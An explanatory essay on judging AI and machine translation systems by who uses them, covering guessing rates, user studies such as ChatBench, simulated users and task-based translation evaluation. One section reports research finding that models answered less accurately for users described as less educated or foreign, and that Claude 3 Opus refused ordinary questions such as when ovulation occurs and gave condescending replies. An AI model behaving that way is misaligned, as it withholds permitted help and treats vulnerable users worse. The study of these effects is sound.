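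Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have these last two guessing rates. The first gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 questions, while the second gives three wrong answers and declines 27. If the skilled person from the earlier example accepts every answer and works alone on the declined questions, they earn 0.60 per question with the first model and 0.86 with the second. They would earn 0.70 without a model, so the first one makes them worse off. It would have to answer about 89 questions correctly to be as useful to them as the second.

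The overall ranking gives guessing little weight. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall score and not guessing counts for 5%. If Astra cut its guessing rate from 59% to 11% and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by only 2.4 points. This weighting may be reasonable for an index that also covers coding and office work, but a person who can't check the answers would want to look up the guessing rate separately.

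A low rate alone doesn't make a good adviser, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. One of the lowest rates, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The test's main score is more useful because it subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 and is also the most accurate, at 79%. Those figures imply it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the ones it doesn't get right. It often guesses when it doesn't know an answer, but it knows enough answers that the guesses do limited harm.

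Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The rate also depends on the reasoning setting. Carbon's rate is 11% when the model is set to reason at length and 4% at the medium setting.

### Benchmark questions with a person in between

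The calculations so far assume that the model gets the same question from a user as it would from a tester. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this assumption on GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. The questions covered school and college mathematics, physics, and moral judgments.

The researchers recruited participants online and paid them a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. Each person answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot. They could use the chatbot however they liked but had to send it at least one message. Some had to try the question themselves before using the chatbot, and others could use it immediately. The data, including two pilot studies, contain 7,336 conversations.

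Chang and colleagues also asked each model every question 50 times with no user involved, using two methods. In the usual benchmark method, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the free-text method, the model responded however it liked and a second model picked out its answer.

The letter-only scores differed from the users' results by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. Letting a model answer as it would in a chat therefore removed about half of the error at little cost, so a tester who can't afford a user study could at least do this.

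GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average in the free-text test. With users, GPT-4o's lead shrank to nine points for people who went straight to the chatbot and five for people who first tried the question themselves. A company that could run Llama cheaply on its own devices might decide that a five-point lead wasn't worth the extra cost.

The scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Having only a few user answers per question lowers the correlation somewhat, but Chang and colleagues calculated that it would still have been 0.88 to 0.94 if users had succeeded exactly as often as the model alone. Adding the users' own accuracy without AI as a predictor, as Bansal's rule suggests, raised the correlation to 0.55 for people who first answered on their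 own and 0.63 for those who didn't.

As with Bean's medical exam questions, these correlations don't show how well benchmark scores rank whole models for users.

### How conversations changed the answers

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters roughly the whole question, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. The figure is approximate because Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations.

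Users working with a model got some questions wrong that the model always answered correctly alone. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the user the correct answer only 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time and a wrong answer 21% of the time. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or had left out a number that the problem needed. Participants in Bean's medical trial more often failed to give the right answer after the model had mentioned it. The difference may come from the task, since a person who gets one clear answer to a maths problem has less to choose from than a person who gets a list of possible illnesses.

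Users also correctly answered some questions that a model almost always got wrong alone. Nearly half of these successes came in conversations where the model did give the right answer, perhaps because the user had phrased the question better. In other cases the model was still wrong and the user chose the right answer anyway. This happened more with Llama, which made more mistakes for users to catch, and helps explain why the gap between the models shrank.

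On balance, the chatbots helped. Among people who tried a question before using the chatbot, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong.

The h in Bansal's rule therefore has to be the chance that the model correctly answers what a particular person types. With GPT-4o, users did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, so a single correction for the effect of users wouldn't work for both models.

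### The same question from a different person

A model may also answer the same question differently depending on what it has been told about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a set of school science questions. Each question came either after a short biography of the user or with no biography. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly in one of the experiments.

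| User's biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| More educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| More educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

A normal benchmark run corresponds to the first row, where GPT-4 and Claude are practically equal. In the last row they are 26 points apart. A school choosing between them for recent immigrants with little education could not have learned of this gap from the usual score.

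GPT-4 lost at most about three points in any of these country and education experiments. But Llama did much worse on science with every biography, including the more educated American's, so low education can't explain those losses. On TruthfulQA, Llama did better with the less educated Iranian's biography than with no biography.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no user biography. In one case it refused to tell a user described as a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing instead. It answered the same question for other users, so it didn't lack the knowledge. Of Claude's responses to less educated users that the researchers annotated by hand while studying refusals, 43.7% were condescending, patronising or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

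Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings is part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach a model to give such users less accurate answers. Training may also discourage a model from answering people it might mislead. They didn't test either explanation.

The biographies are the weakest part of the study. Language models wrote many of them, and the researchers admit that they are caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The results also seem to depend a lot on the exact text. Claude got 69.3% of the science questions right for the less educated Iranian in the table, but about 80% in another experiment with different biographies of less educated Iranians. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how current models behave.

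Few people give their biography before asking about the water cycle, but the researchers point out that ChatGPT's memory feature carries details about users from one conversation to the next, which could have a similar effect. People also reveal how fluent they are by the way they write. *Lost in Translation* (2026) isolates this signal by translating Chinese prompts into English at several levels of proficiency. The less fluent versions stayed about as close to the original meaning as the fluent ones, with a correlation of only 0.06 between fluency and similarity. A tester could use such prompts to check whether a model serves less fluent writers as well as others, without inventing a life story for each.

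### Training a simulated user

Chang and colleagues wanted a cheaper substitute for their participants, so they told GPT-4o to play a person trying to answer a benchmark question with the help of an AI system. GPT-4o wrote an opening message, and after each reply it either sent another message or chose its answer. This untrained simulator was much too successful because it didn't make the mistakes that people make. The simulated patients in Bean's trial had the same fault.

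They then trained the simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions to produce the person's opening message, each later message and the final answer. They tested it on the other 159 questions by generating ten conversations per question and comparing the simulated users' accuracy with that of real users. They kept only questions with at least five real answers.

| What predicts users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
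| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training the simulator raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama, which Chang and colleagues describe as a gain of 22 to 26 points. But the free-text score, which involves no simulated user, predicted people's results better than the untrained simulator did. The trained simulator's correlation was higher than the free-text score's by 0.14 for GPT-4o and by only 0.04 for Llama, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 124 questions.

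The test questions covered the same subjects as the training questions, and the real users came from the same pool and used the same two models. The results therefore don't show whether the simulator could predict how well people would do with a new model, or how well a different group would do. An evaluator who wanted to simulate teenagers or people who write little English would probably need to collect conversations from them first.

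Later work suggests that it is easier to make a simulator sound like a person than to make it behave like one. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used simulated players who could consult an AI assistant while playing the board game Othello. Adding 14 examples of real players' messages to the prompt raised the similarity in style between simulated and real messages from 0.88 to 0.97, but simulated players were still more likely than real ones to name exact squares on the board. When simulated players thought aloud, the assistant was more likely to give them the correct answer, whereas it was less likely to do so when real players thought aloud. The researchers decided to use real players' messages for their main experiment.

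*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The agent was the same throughout. The simulated users were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, asked for clarification differently and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. The simulated users also often rated the agent more favourably than people did.

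An agent that never has to deal with a vague or annoyed customer may look better than it is. The paper still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, as long as evaluators test any claim about real users with real people.

Unrealistic simulators can also affect the assistants themselves, because developers increasingly train assistants in conversations with simulated users. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), this training has consistently relied on language models that merely play the role of a user. An assistant trained this way gets little practice with users who leave the important number out of a maths problem, a common reason for failure among Chang's participants.

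## Machine translation: predicting which system suits which job

Chang and colleagues' simulator stands in for chatbot users. In the late 1990s, a US government project tried a different shortcut with machine translation. It planned to study users once, to learn how good a translation each kind of work needs, and then test every new system without them.

A bad translation can still be useful for some jobs. An analyst who wants to know whether a Japanese news article is about crime may need only a few recognisable words, while an editor who wants to publish it in English needs nearly everything to be right.

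### A ladder of jobs

White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, set out the plan for the project, which they called the MT Proficiency Scale. They interviewed government analysts who work with translated documents and listed their jobs. The table gives these jobs in the order the researchers first guessed, starting with the one that tolerates the fewest translation errors.

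| Job | What the analyst does |
| --- | --- |
| Publishing | Produces a correct document in fluent English |
| Gisting | Summarises the document |
| Extraction | Picks out specified facts, such as names and dates |
| Triage | Ranks relevant documents by importance |
| Detection | Finds documents of interest |
| Filtering | Discards irrelevant documents |

If the order is right, a system that is good enough for one job is good enough for every job below it and probably not for those above. A buyer could then tell from a system's position on the scale which jobs it can do. White and Taylor realised that the order might vary, and that detection might sometimes need a better translation than extraction. They thought the scale would still work as long as the jobs at the two ends stayed the same, since sorting documents by topic must always be easier than technical editing.

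### Seventeen analysts and fifteen translations

To check the order, the team reused Japanese newspaper articles from a 1994 DARPA evaluation, along with English translations by several programs and by professional translators. Seventeen analysts from various government agencies, all of whom normally worked in English, took part between March and May 1999. Each did the exercise closest to their usual job. *Task-Based Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Doyon, White and Taylor, 1999) describes the exercises.

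In the first, the "snap judgment", analysts looked quickly at 15 translations and sorted them by whether they could use them for their job. The researchers suspected that people would say yes to be cooperative, so they also had the analysts do a version of the job:

- For filtering, analysts decided whether each text was relevant to a given subject, such as crime.
- For detection, they sorted the texts into subjects.
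- For triage, they ranked texts on the same subject by their relevance to a specific problem.
- For extraction, they marked the names, places, dates and sums of money.
- For gisting, they rated from 1 to 5 how much of the key content of a professional translation they could find in the machine's version. Nobody had to write a summary.

A third exercise asked them to point out what had made a text hard to use.

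| Job | Translations judged usable at a glance | Translations acceptable in the exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gisting | 27% | 29% |
| Triage | 31% | 47% |
| Extraction | 28% | 50% |
| Filtering | 62% | 53% |
| Detection | 67% | 67% |

These figures come from *Determining the Tolerance of Text-handling Tasks for MT Output*, by White, Doyon and Talbott. The paper reports that the two exercises put the jobs in the same order, but triage and extraction change places. The difference between 47% and 50% is too small to matter, as 47% is seven texts out of 15 and 50% is an average of three and four texts out of seven.

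Detection was easier than filtering, which the team had not expected. White, Doyon and Talbott (2000) explain in *Task Tolerance of MT Output in Integrated Text Processes* that a few key words are often enough to recognise a subject. Triage was harder than expected because analysts must understand documents to rank them by importance.

### How the pass marks worked

The right-hand column depends on what counts as acceptable, and the researchers had no independent standard for that. For most of the jobs, they averaged the analysts' scores over the texts and counted a text as acceptable if it scored above the average.

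In the gisting exercise, the seven texts scored 4.64, 2.98, 2.15, 2.10, 2.00, 1.93 and 1.85. The pass mark was the average, 2.52, so two texts passed. The 4.64 was for a professional translation, which raised the average. With a pass mark of 2, five texts would have passed, and gisting would have looked about as tolerant as detection.

A pass mark of this kind separates better texts from worse ones, but it doesn't show how good a translation has to be for the job. In detection, the pass mark was 82% for texts about crime and 50% for texts about government and politics, so a text that half the analysts sorted correctly would fail in the first subject and pass in the second. In extraction, one of the professional translations failed on precision, the share of marked items that were correct, with 81.5% against a pass mark of 87.7%. A machine translation in which analysts had found only 39.5%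 of the items passed with 92.8%.

The groups were also tiny, with three analysts for gisting, three for extraction and four for detection. But the snap judgments, which didn't rely on these pass marks, divide the jobs in much the same way. Most of the translations were good enough for filtering and detection, but fewer than a third were good enough for the other three jobs. That broad division is probably sound, though the finer order is not well established.

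### From errors to a short test

The team needed analysts only to build the scale. It wanted to place new systems on the scale with a test that required no analysts, and planned to build that test from what it called border texts, which are translations just good enough for one job but not quite good enough for the next one up.

If a text is good enough for detection but not for triage, some of its errors must get in the way of triage. The researchers would rule out the kinds of error that also appear in texts acceptable for triage. They would sort the remaining errors into types, using descriptions from language teaching of how Japanese and English differ, and write short Japanese passages that each contain one of the difficulties. A new system would translate the passages, and a person would mark the results against expert translations. The point in the series where the system began to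 fail would determine its place on the scale of tasks.

White and Taylor give an example of an error that might affect extraction. In a professional translation, a class had about 30 students, 70% of them Japanese. A program rendered the second part as "the inside seven tenths was the Japanese person". A reader could tell that the text mentions Japanese people, which may be enough to sort it, but would have trouble filling in a form with the number of students. So a system that fails on passages with numbers should rank below extraction.

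White and Taylor also planned to have users do the same exercises with a new system's output and compare the results with the test's predictions. They decided against using an automatic extraction program instead of people because its own mistakes would confuse the results.

The project's papers up to 2000 don't report any such check on a new system. By then the team had a preliminary classification of errors but still had to build and validate the test. The researchers had added translations by a newer version of one program and by another system, but the analysts did the same exercises with these as with the rest. They also had too few texts from each system to place any system on the scale. White (2000), in *Toward an Automated, Task-Based MT Evaluation Strategy*, was already discussing how to generate such tests for many other languages.

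*Scaling the ISLE Taxonomy* (Miller and Vanni, 2001) proposed predicting which jobs a system suits from several scores instead of its position on a single scale. The scores included the share of names translated correctly, the number of grammatical corrections each sentence needed, and the clarity of each sentence. Separate scores could help identify a system that gets names right but muddles the sentences around them, and so might suit extraction but not gisting. However, Miller and Vanni had tested the scoring only on two news articles translated by three Spanish–English systems, and had not yet connected the scores to any job.

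### Who, when and where

In the most thorough study of jobs of intermediate difficulty, *Task-based Evaluation of Machine Translation (MT) Engines* (2006), Voss and Tate chose three jobs to test Arabic–English systems. They expected every system to support sorting texts by topic, some to support finding every mention of who, when or where in a text, and none to support filling in a form about an event. A pilot reported in Laoudi, Tate and Voss's *Task-based MT Evaluation* (2006) provisionally confirmed that the form was beyond the systems of the time.

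Fifty-nine people each read 18 short translated news articles, six from each of three systems, and marked one kind of item in each article. The rule-based system used dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand. The statistical system had learned from large collections of Arabic and English text. The substitution system replaced Arabic phrases with English ones and mostly left them in the Arabic order. Voss and Tate expected it to do worst.

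| | Rule-based | Statistical | Substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items in the original that people marked correctly | 38% | 49% | 44% |
| Items they missed completely | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Share of their marked items that were wrong | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| BLEU score | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The remaining items were partly right. People found significantly fewer items with the rule-based system than with the other two, and made significantly fewer wrong marks with the statistical system than with the other two. Voss and Tate treated the other differences as possibly due to chance, and concluded that no single ranking held across the board.

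That conclusion mainly affects which system ranks second, since the statistical system was best or practically tied on every measure. For every 1,000 items in the originals, people using the substitution system marked about 62 more correctly than people using the rule-based one, but also made about 24 more wrong marks. An analyst should therefore prefer the substitution system unless a wrong item does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone listing places to look into might accept the extra wrong marks, but someone deciding whom to arrest should not. The difference in wrong marks could be due to chance, so the figure of two and a half is very rough. Voss and Tate were working on a score of this type, in which users would decide how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

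The kind of item mattered too. People looking for names and organisations found 48% of them with the statistical system and 47% with the substitution system, but 9% of what they marked was wrong with the first system and 19% with the second. With dates and times, the statistical system also led clearly on correct items, by 47% to 41%.

### Automatic scores and the same readers

BLEU, the score in the last row, is the best-known automatic measure of translation. It counts how many words and short sequences of words in the output also appear in one or more human translations of the same text. The statistical system came first both on BLEU and in the readers' results, but the substitution system had the lowest BLEU score, while readers found the fewest items with the rule-based system.

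Tate (2008), in *A Statistical Analysis of Automated MT Evaluation Metrics for Assessments*, compared four automatic scores with the same readers' results. For whole systems, the correlations with the share of items found ranged from 0.47 to 0.87. Each correlation was based on only three systems, and Tate warned against reading much into them. METEOR and TER put the systems in the same order as the readers' results did, and the other two scores didn't.

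Tate then compared the scores of individual documents with how many items a reader found in each. The correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.24. Removing one outlier, which had extremely high automatic scores but slightly below-average results with readers, raised them to between 0.23 and 0.28. Part of the weakness is inevitable, because each result comes from one person reading one document, and a document's score can't predict how good that person is at the task. But Tate also doubted that one could learn much from the automatic scores beyond which system had produced the text.

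The automatic score might help the agency choose a system, but it is seriously limited for an analyst, because it gives little guidance on whether to trust a particular translation.

### Translators and administrators

The European Commission had both kinds of reader. In 2000 its staff machine-translated about 420,000 pages. Yuste-Rodrigo and Braun-Chen report in *Comparative Evaluation of the Linguistic Output of MT Systems* that about 185,000 of those pages were for the Translation Service. Administrators requested the rest, usually to find out what a document in a language they didn't know was about.

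A translator corrects the output until it is fit to publish, and stops using the system if correcting takes longer than translating from scratch. An administrator wants to understand the text now, and may never show it to anyone. Yuste-Rodrigo and Braun-Chen sorted the usual measures by who needs them:

| Measure | Translators | Administrators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each sentence (grammar, vocabulary, punctuation) | Yes | |
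| Fidelity to the original | Yes | |
| Ease of understanding | | Yes |
| Correct technical terms | Yes | Yes |
| Informativeness | | Yes |
| Ease of correction | Yes | |

In April 2001, five linguists and translators rated the output of three systems on four short texts. The Commission's own system did best on the Commission's documents, and the World Health Organization's system did best on a text about antibiotics. A commercial product that nobody had adapted to either organisation came last. These results are useful to a buyer, but they don't show which system suits translators and which suits administrators. No administrators took part, and the team ran out of time before measuring ease of correction or informativeness, the two measures closest to what each group does with a text.

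The table's entry for fidelity is questionable. Fidelity matters to translators because unfaithful passages take time to fix, but they can read the original and correct the mistake. An administrator who doesn't know the language can't tell that anything is wrong. If the text says that a payment is due in March and the translation says May, a translator can fix the error in a few seconds, but an administrator who relies on the translation misses the deadline. Fidelity should therefore probably count for more with administrators, even though they will never ask for it.

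### From a description of the user to a choice of measures

Yuste-Rodrigo and Braun-Chen chose their measures from a framework that grew out of the EAGLES group's efforts to make such choices systematic, but they found the process slow and subjective.

King's *Evaluation Design* reduces the method to four steps: establish the requirements, specify the evaluation, design how to carry it out, and carry it out. Most of the work is in the first two. The evaluator decides what the evaluation is for, what is being tested and which of its qualities matter, then chooses a measure for each quality and how much weight to give it. The weights reflect the user's priorities. King compares this with choosing a university course. One applicant rejects any course without good swimming facilities, while another would like a pool but will do without one if the teaching is good.

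King and Maegaard (1998), in *Issues in Natural Language Systems Evaluation*, apply the method to spelling checkers. A native speaker may only need the program to flag a mistake, because they know the right spelling once they look at the word. A foreign learner needs the program to suggest the right word, preferably first in the list. So suggestion quality gets a low weight in the native speaker's profile and a high weight in the learner's. A related project, TEMAA, automated much of the testing by corrupting correct words according to rules, such as doubling a letter or swapping two, and running the checkers on the results. King points out that evaluators could choose rules that reproduce the mistakes of schoolchildren or second-language learners.

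In *The FEMTI guidelines for contextual MT evaluation*, Estrella, Popescu-Belis and King describe a website for planning evaluations of machine translation. The evaluator picks features of the context, such as the purpose of the translation and the reader's knowledge of the languages, from a list. A table links each feature to qualities in a second list and gives each link a weight. The program adds up the weights and suggests the qualities with the highest totals, and the evaluator chooses measures for them. For someone buying a system to monitor a large volume of incoming texts, the suggested plan might cover terminology, consistency, speed and cost. For someone translating product manuals for customers, it would emphasise fidelity, readability and punctuation.

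The calculation for the Commission's two groups could go as follows, using invented weights of 3 for a strong link, 2 for a medium one and 1 for a weak one.

| Feature of the context | Fidelity | Readability | Terminology | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader doesn't know the original language | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader needs the text within the hour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reader will correct the text for publication | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
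| Reader handles many texts on one subject | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first two rows describe an administrator, with totals of 3, 3, 1 and 3. The last two describe a translator, with totals of 2, 1, 6 and 1. Suppose the evaluator has given each of two systems a mark out of 10 for every quality.

| | Fidelity | Readability | Terminology | Speed | Administrator's average | Translator's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
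| System P | 7 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| System Q | 7 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

For system P, the administrators' weighted average is (3×7 + 3×9 + 1×4 + 3×9) / 10 = 7.9. The administrators should use P and the translators should use Q, although a plain average of the four marks would rank P first for everyone (7.25 against 6.5 for Q).

A weighted average also lets high marks make up for a serious fault. A third system with marks of 2 for fidelity, 10 for readability, 8 for terminology and 10 for speed would score 7.4 for the administrator and beat system Q, although it regularly misrepresents the original. King's example of the swimmer suggests setting a minimum that no other quality can make up for. A minimum of 6 for fidelity would rule out the third system.

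The weights are hard to determine. FEMTI's table has about 100 rows and 100 columns, and its organisers filled it partly by asking experts. At two conference tutorials, in 2007 and 2008, small groups of participants described a scenario and proposed links. The first scenario was choosing Chinese press articles about the Beijing Olympics for people to translate. All four groups agreed that the purpose was to take in information, but they disagreed on whether the task was searching, extracting facts or routing documents. Groups agreed more in 2008, when the scenario was more detailed and concerned monitoring news of disease outbreaks.

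These links record what experts believe users need. King and Maegaard distinguish measures that are valid in themselves from measures that are valid only because they correlate with something else, as when an insurer uses family illness to predict how long a customer will live. Most of FEMTI's links need the second kind of validity, which opinions at a tutorial can't provide. The Proficiency Scale was at least an attempt to derive its links from people at work, but it forced them into a single ranking. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by running the analysts' exercises with many systems and estimating the weights from the results.

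Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) warn in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* that two experiments reporting "fluency" may not have measured the same thing, and they propose standard names and definitions. Without these, a weight for fluency based on one evaluator's definition may be wrong for another's scores.

### Fluent translations that the reader can't check

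Miller and Vanni's clarity score gave full marks to any sentence with a clear meaning, even if it was not the meaning of the original. They accepted this partly because fidelity had its own score, and they cited a view from 1978 that a translation is unlikely to be both coherent and totally wrong. That was reasonable when bad output was recognizably bad, as it was for the analysts of 1999, who could tell that something had gone wrong with the class of Japanese students.

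Modern systems produce fluent text even when they mistranslate, so readers can't count on awkward wording to alert them to errors. This problem is clearest for patients reading discharge instructions and for clinicians deciding whether to hand over a translation they can't read. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) studied the clinicians' decision in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, using instructions from emergency departments. Some doctors saw an automatic estimate of the translation's quality, and others saw a machine translation of it back into English. The quality estimate helped doctors rely on the translations more appropriately. The back-translation helped them catch more of the errors that could harm a patient, which the estimate often missed.

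In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested similar aids on people who knew only one of the two languages. Participants decided whether a translation was good enough to share, first without help and then with it. Back-translations, written explanations, and tables of questions and answers about the content significantly improved their decisions, and the tables helped most. Highlighting likely errors did not significantly improve them, perhaps because people who can't read the highlighted words have to guess how serious the possible errors are.

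For such readers, an evaluator should count the bad translations that people go on to use. Suppose system S mistranslates something important in 10 of every 100 leaflets and gives the reader no way to notice. System T makes such errors in 15 of every 100, but its back-translation leads the nurse to stop 10 of those and call an interpreter. Of every 100 patients, 10 get a wrong leaflet with S and 5 with T, even though S translates more accurately. The evaluator should also count the good leaflets that the nurse stops by mistake, because each one takes up an interpreter's time.

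### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

The aim of the Proficiency Scale, to work out from a short test which jobs a system can do, has returned with general language models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate what tasks demand and what models can do on the same 18 scales, which cover abilities such as comprehension and reasoning as well as knowledge of various fields. A language model rates each test question's demands by following written descriptions of the levels. A model's ability on a scale is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time. The method predicts whether a model will succeed at a new question by comparing the question's demands with the model's abilities.

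An invented example with two of the scales shows how this differs from a single score. Model X has an ability of 4 in comprehension and 2 in medical knowledge, and model Y has 3 in both.

| Task | Comprehension needed | Medical knowledge needed | Likely better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untangle a long, confusing letter from a hospital's billing office | 4 | 1 | X |
| Say whether two uncommon drugs are safe together | 2 | 3 | Y |

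Their average ability is the same, so an overall score would not help a buyer choose, but the profile would. It also avoids the assumption behind the ladder of jobs, that any system good enough for extraction is good enough for everything below it. Because the ratings apply to single questions, the method can also predict performance on a task that no benchmark contains, provided someone can rate the task's demands.

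The method predicts whether the model will succeed, but not whether its user will. A discharge leaflet is equally hard for the model to translate whether the reader is a bilingual nurse or a patient who knows only one of the languages, so the method predicts the same chance of success for both. But the patient may take a wrong dose that the nurse would notice. The question may also change when a person asks it, as when participants in Chang and colleagues' study left out a number the model needed.

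An evaluator could better judge whether a model suits a user by rating how demanding it is to answer people's real messages instead of tidy test questions. A vague message should get a higher rating, since the model has to work out what is missing. The evaluator would also need to rate what the answer demands of the reader, such as the medical knowledge needed to spot a wrong dose, and to profile the reader on the same scales. The analysts' exercises of 1999 are a reasonable template for collecting the data, but the pass marks should come from the job itself.
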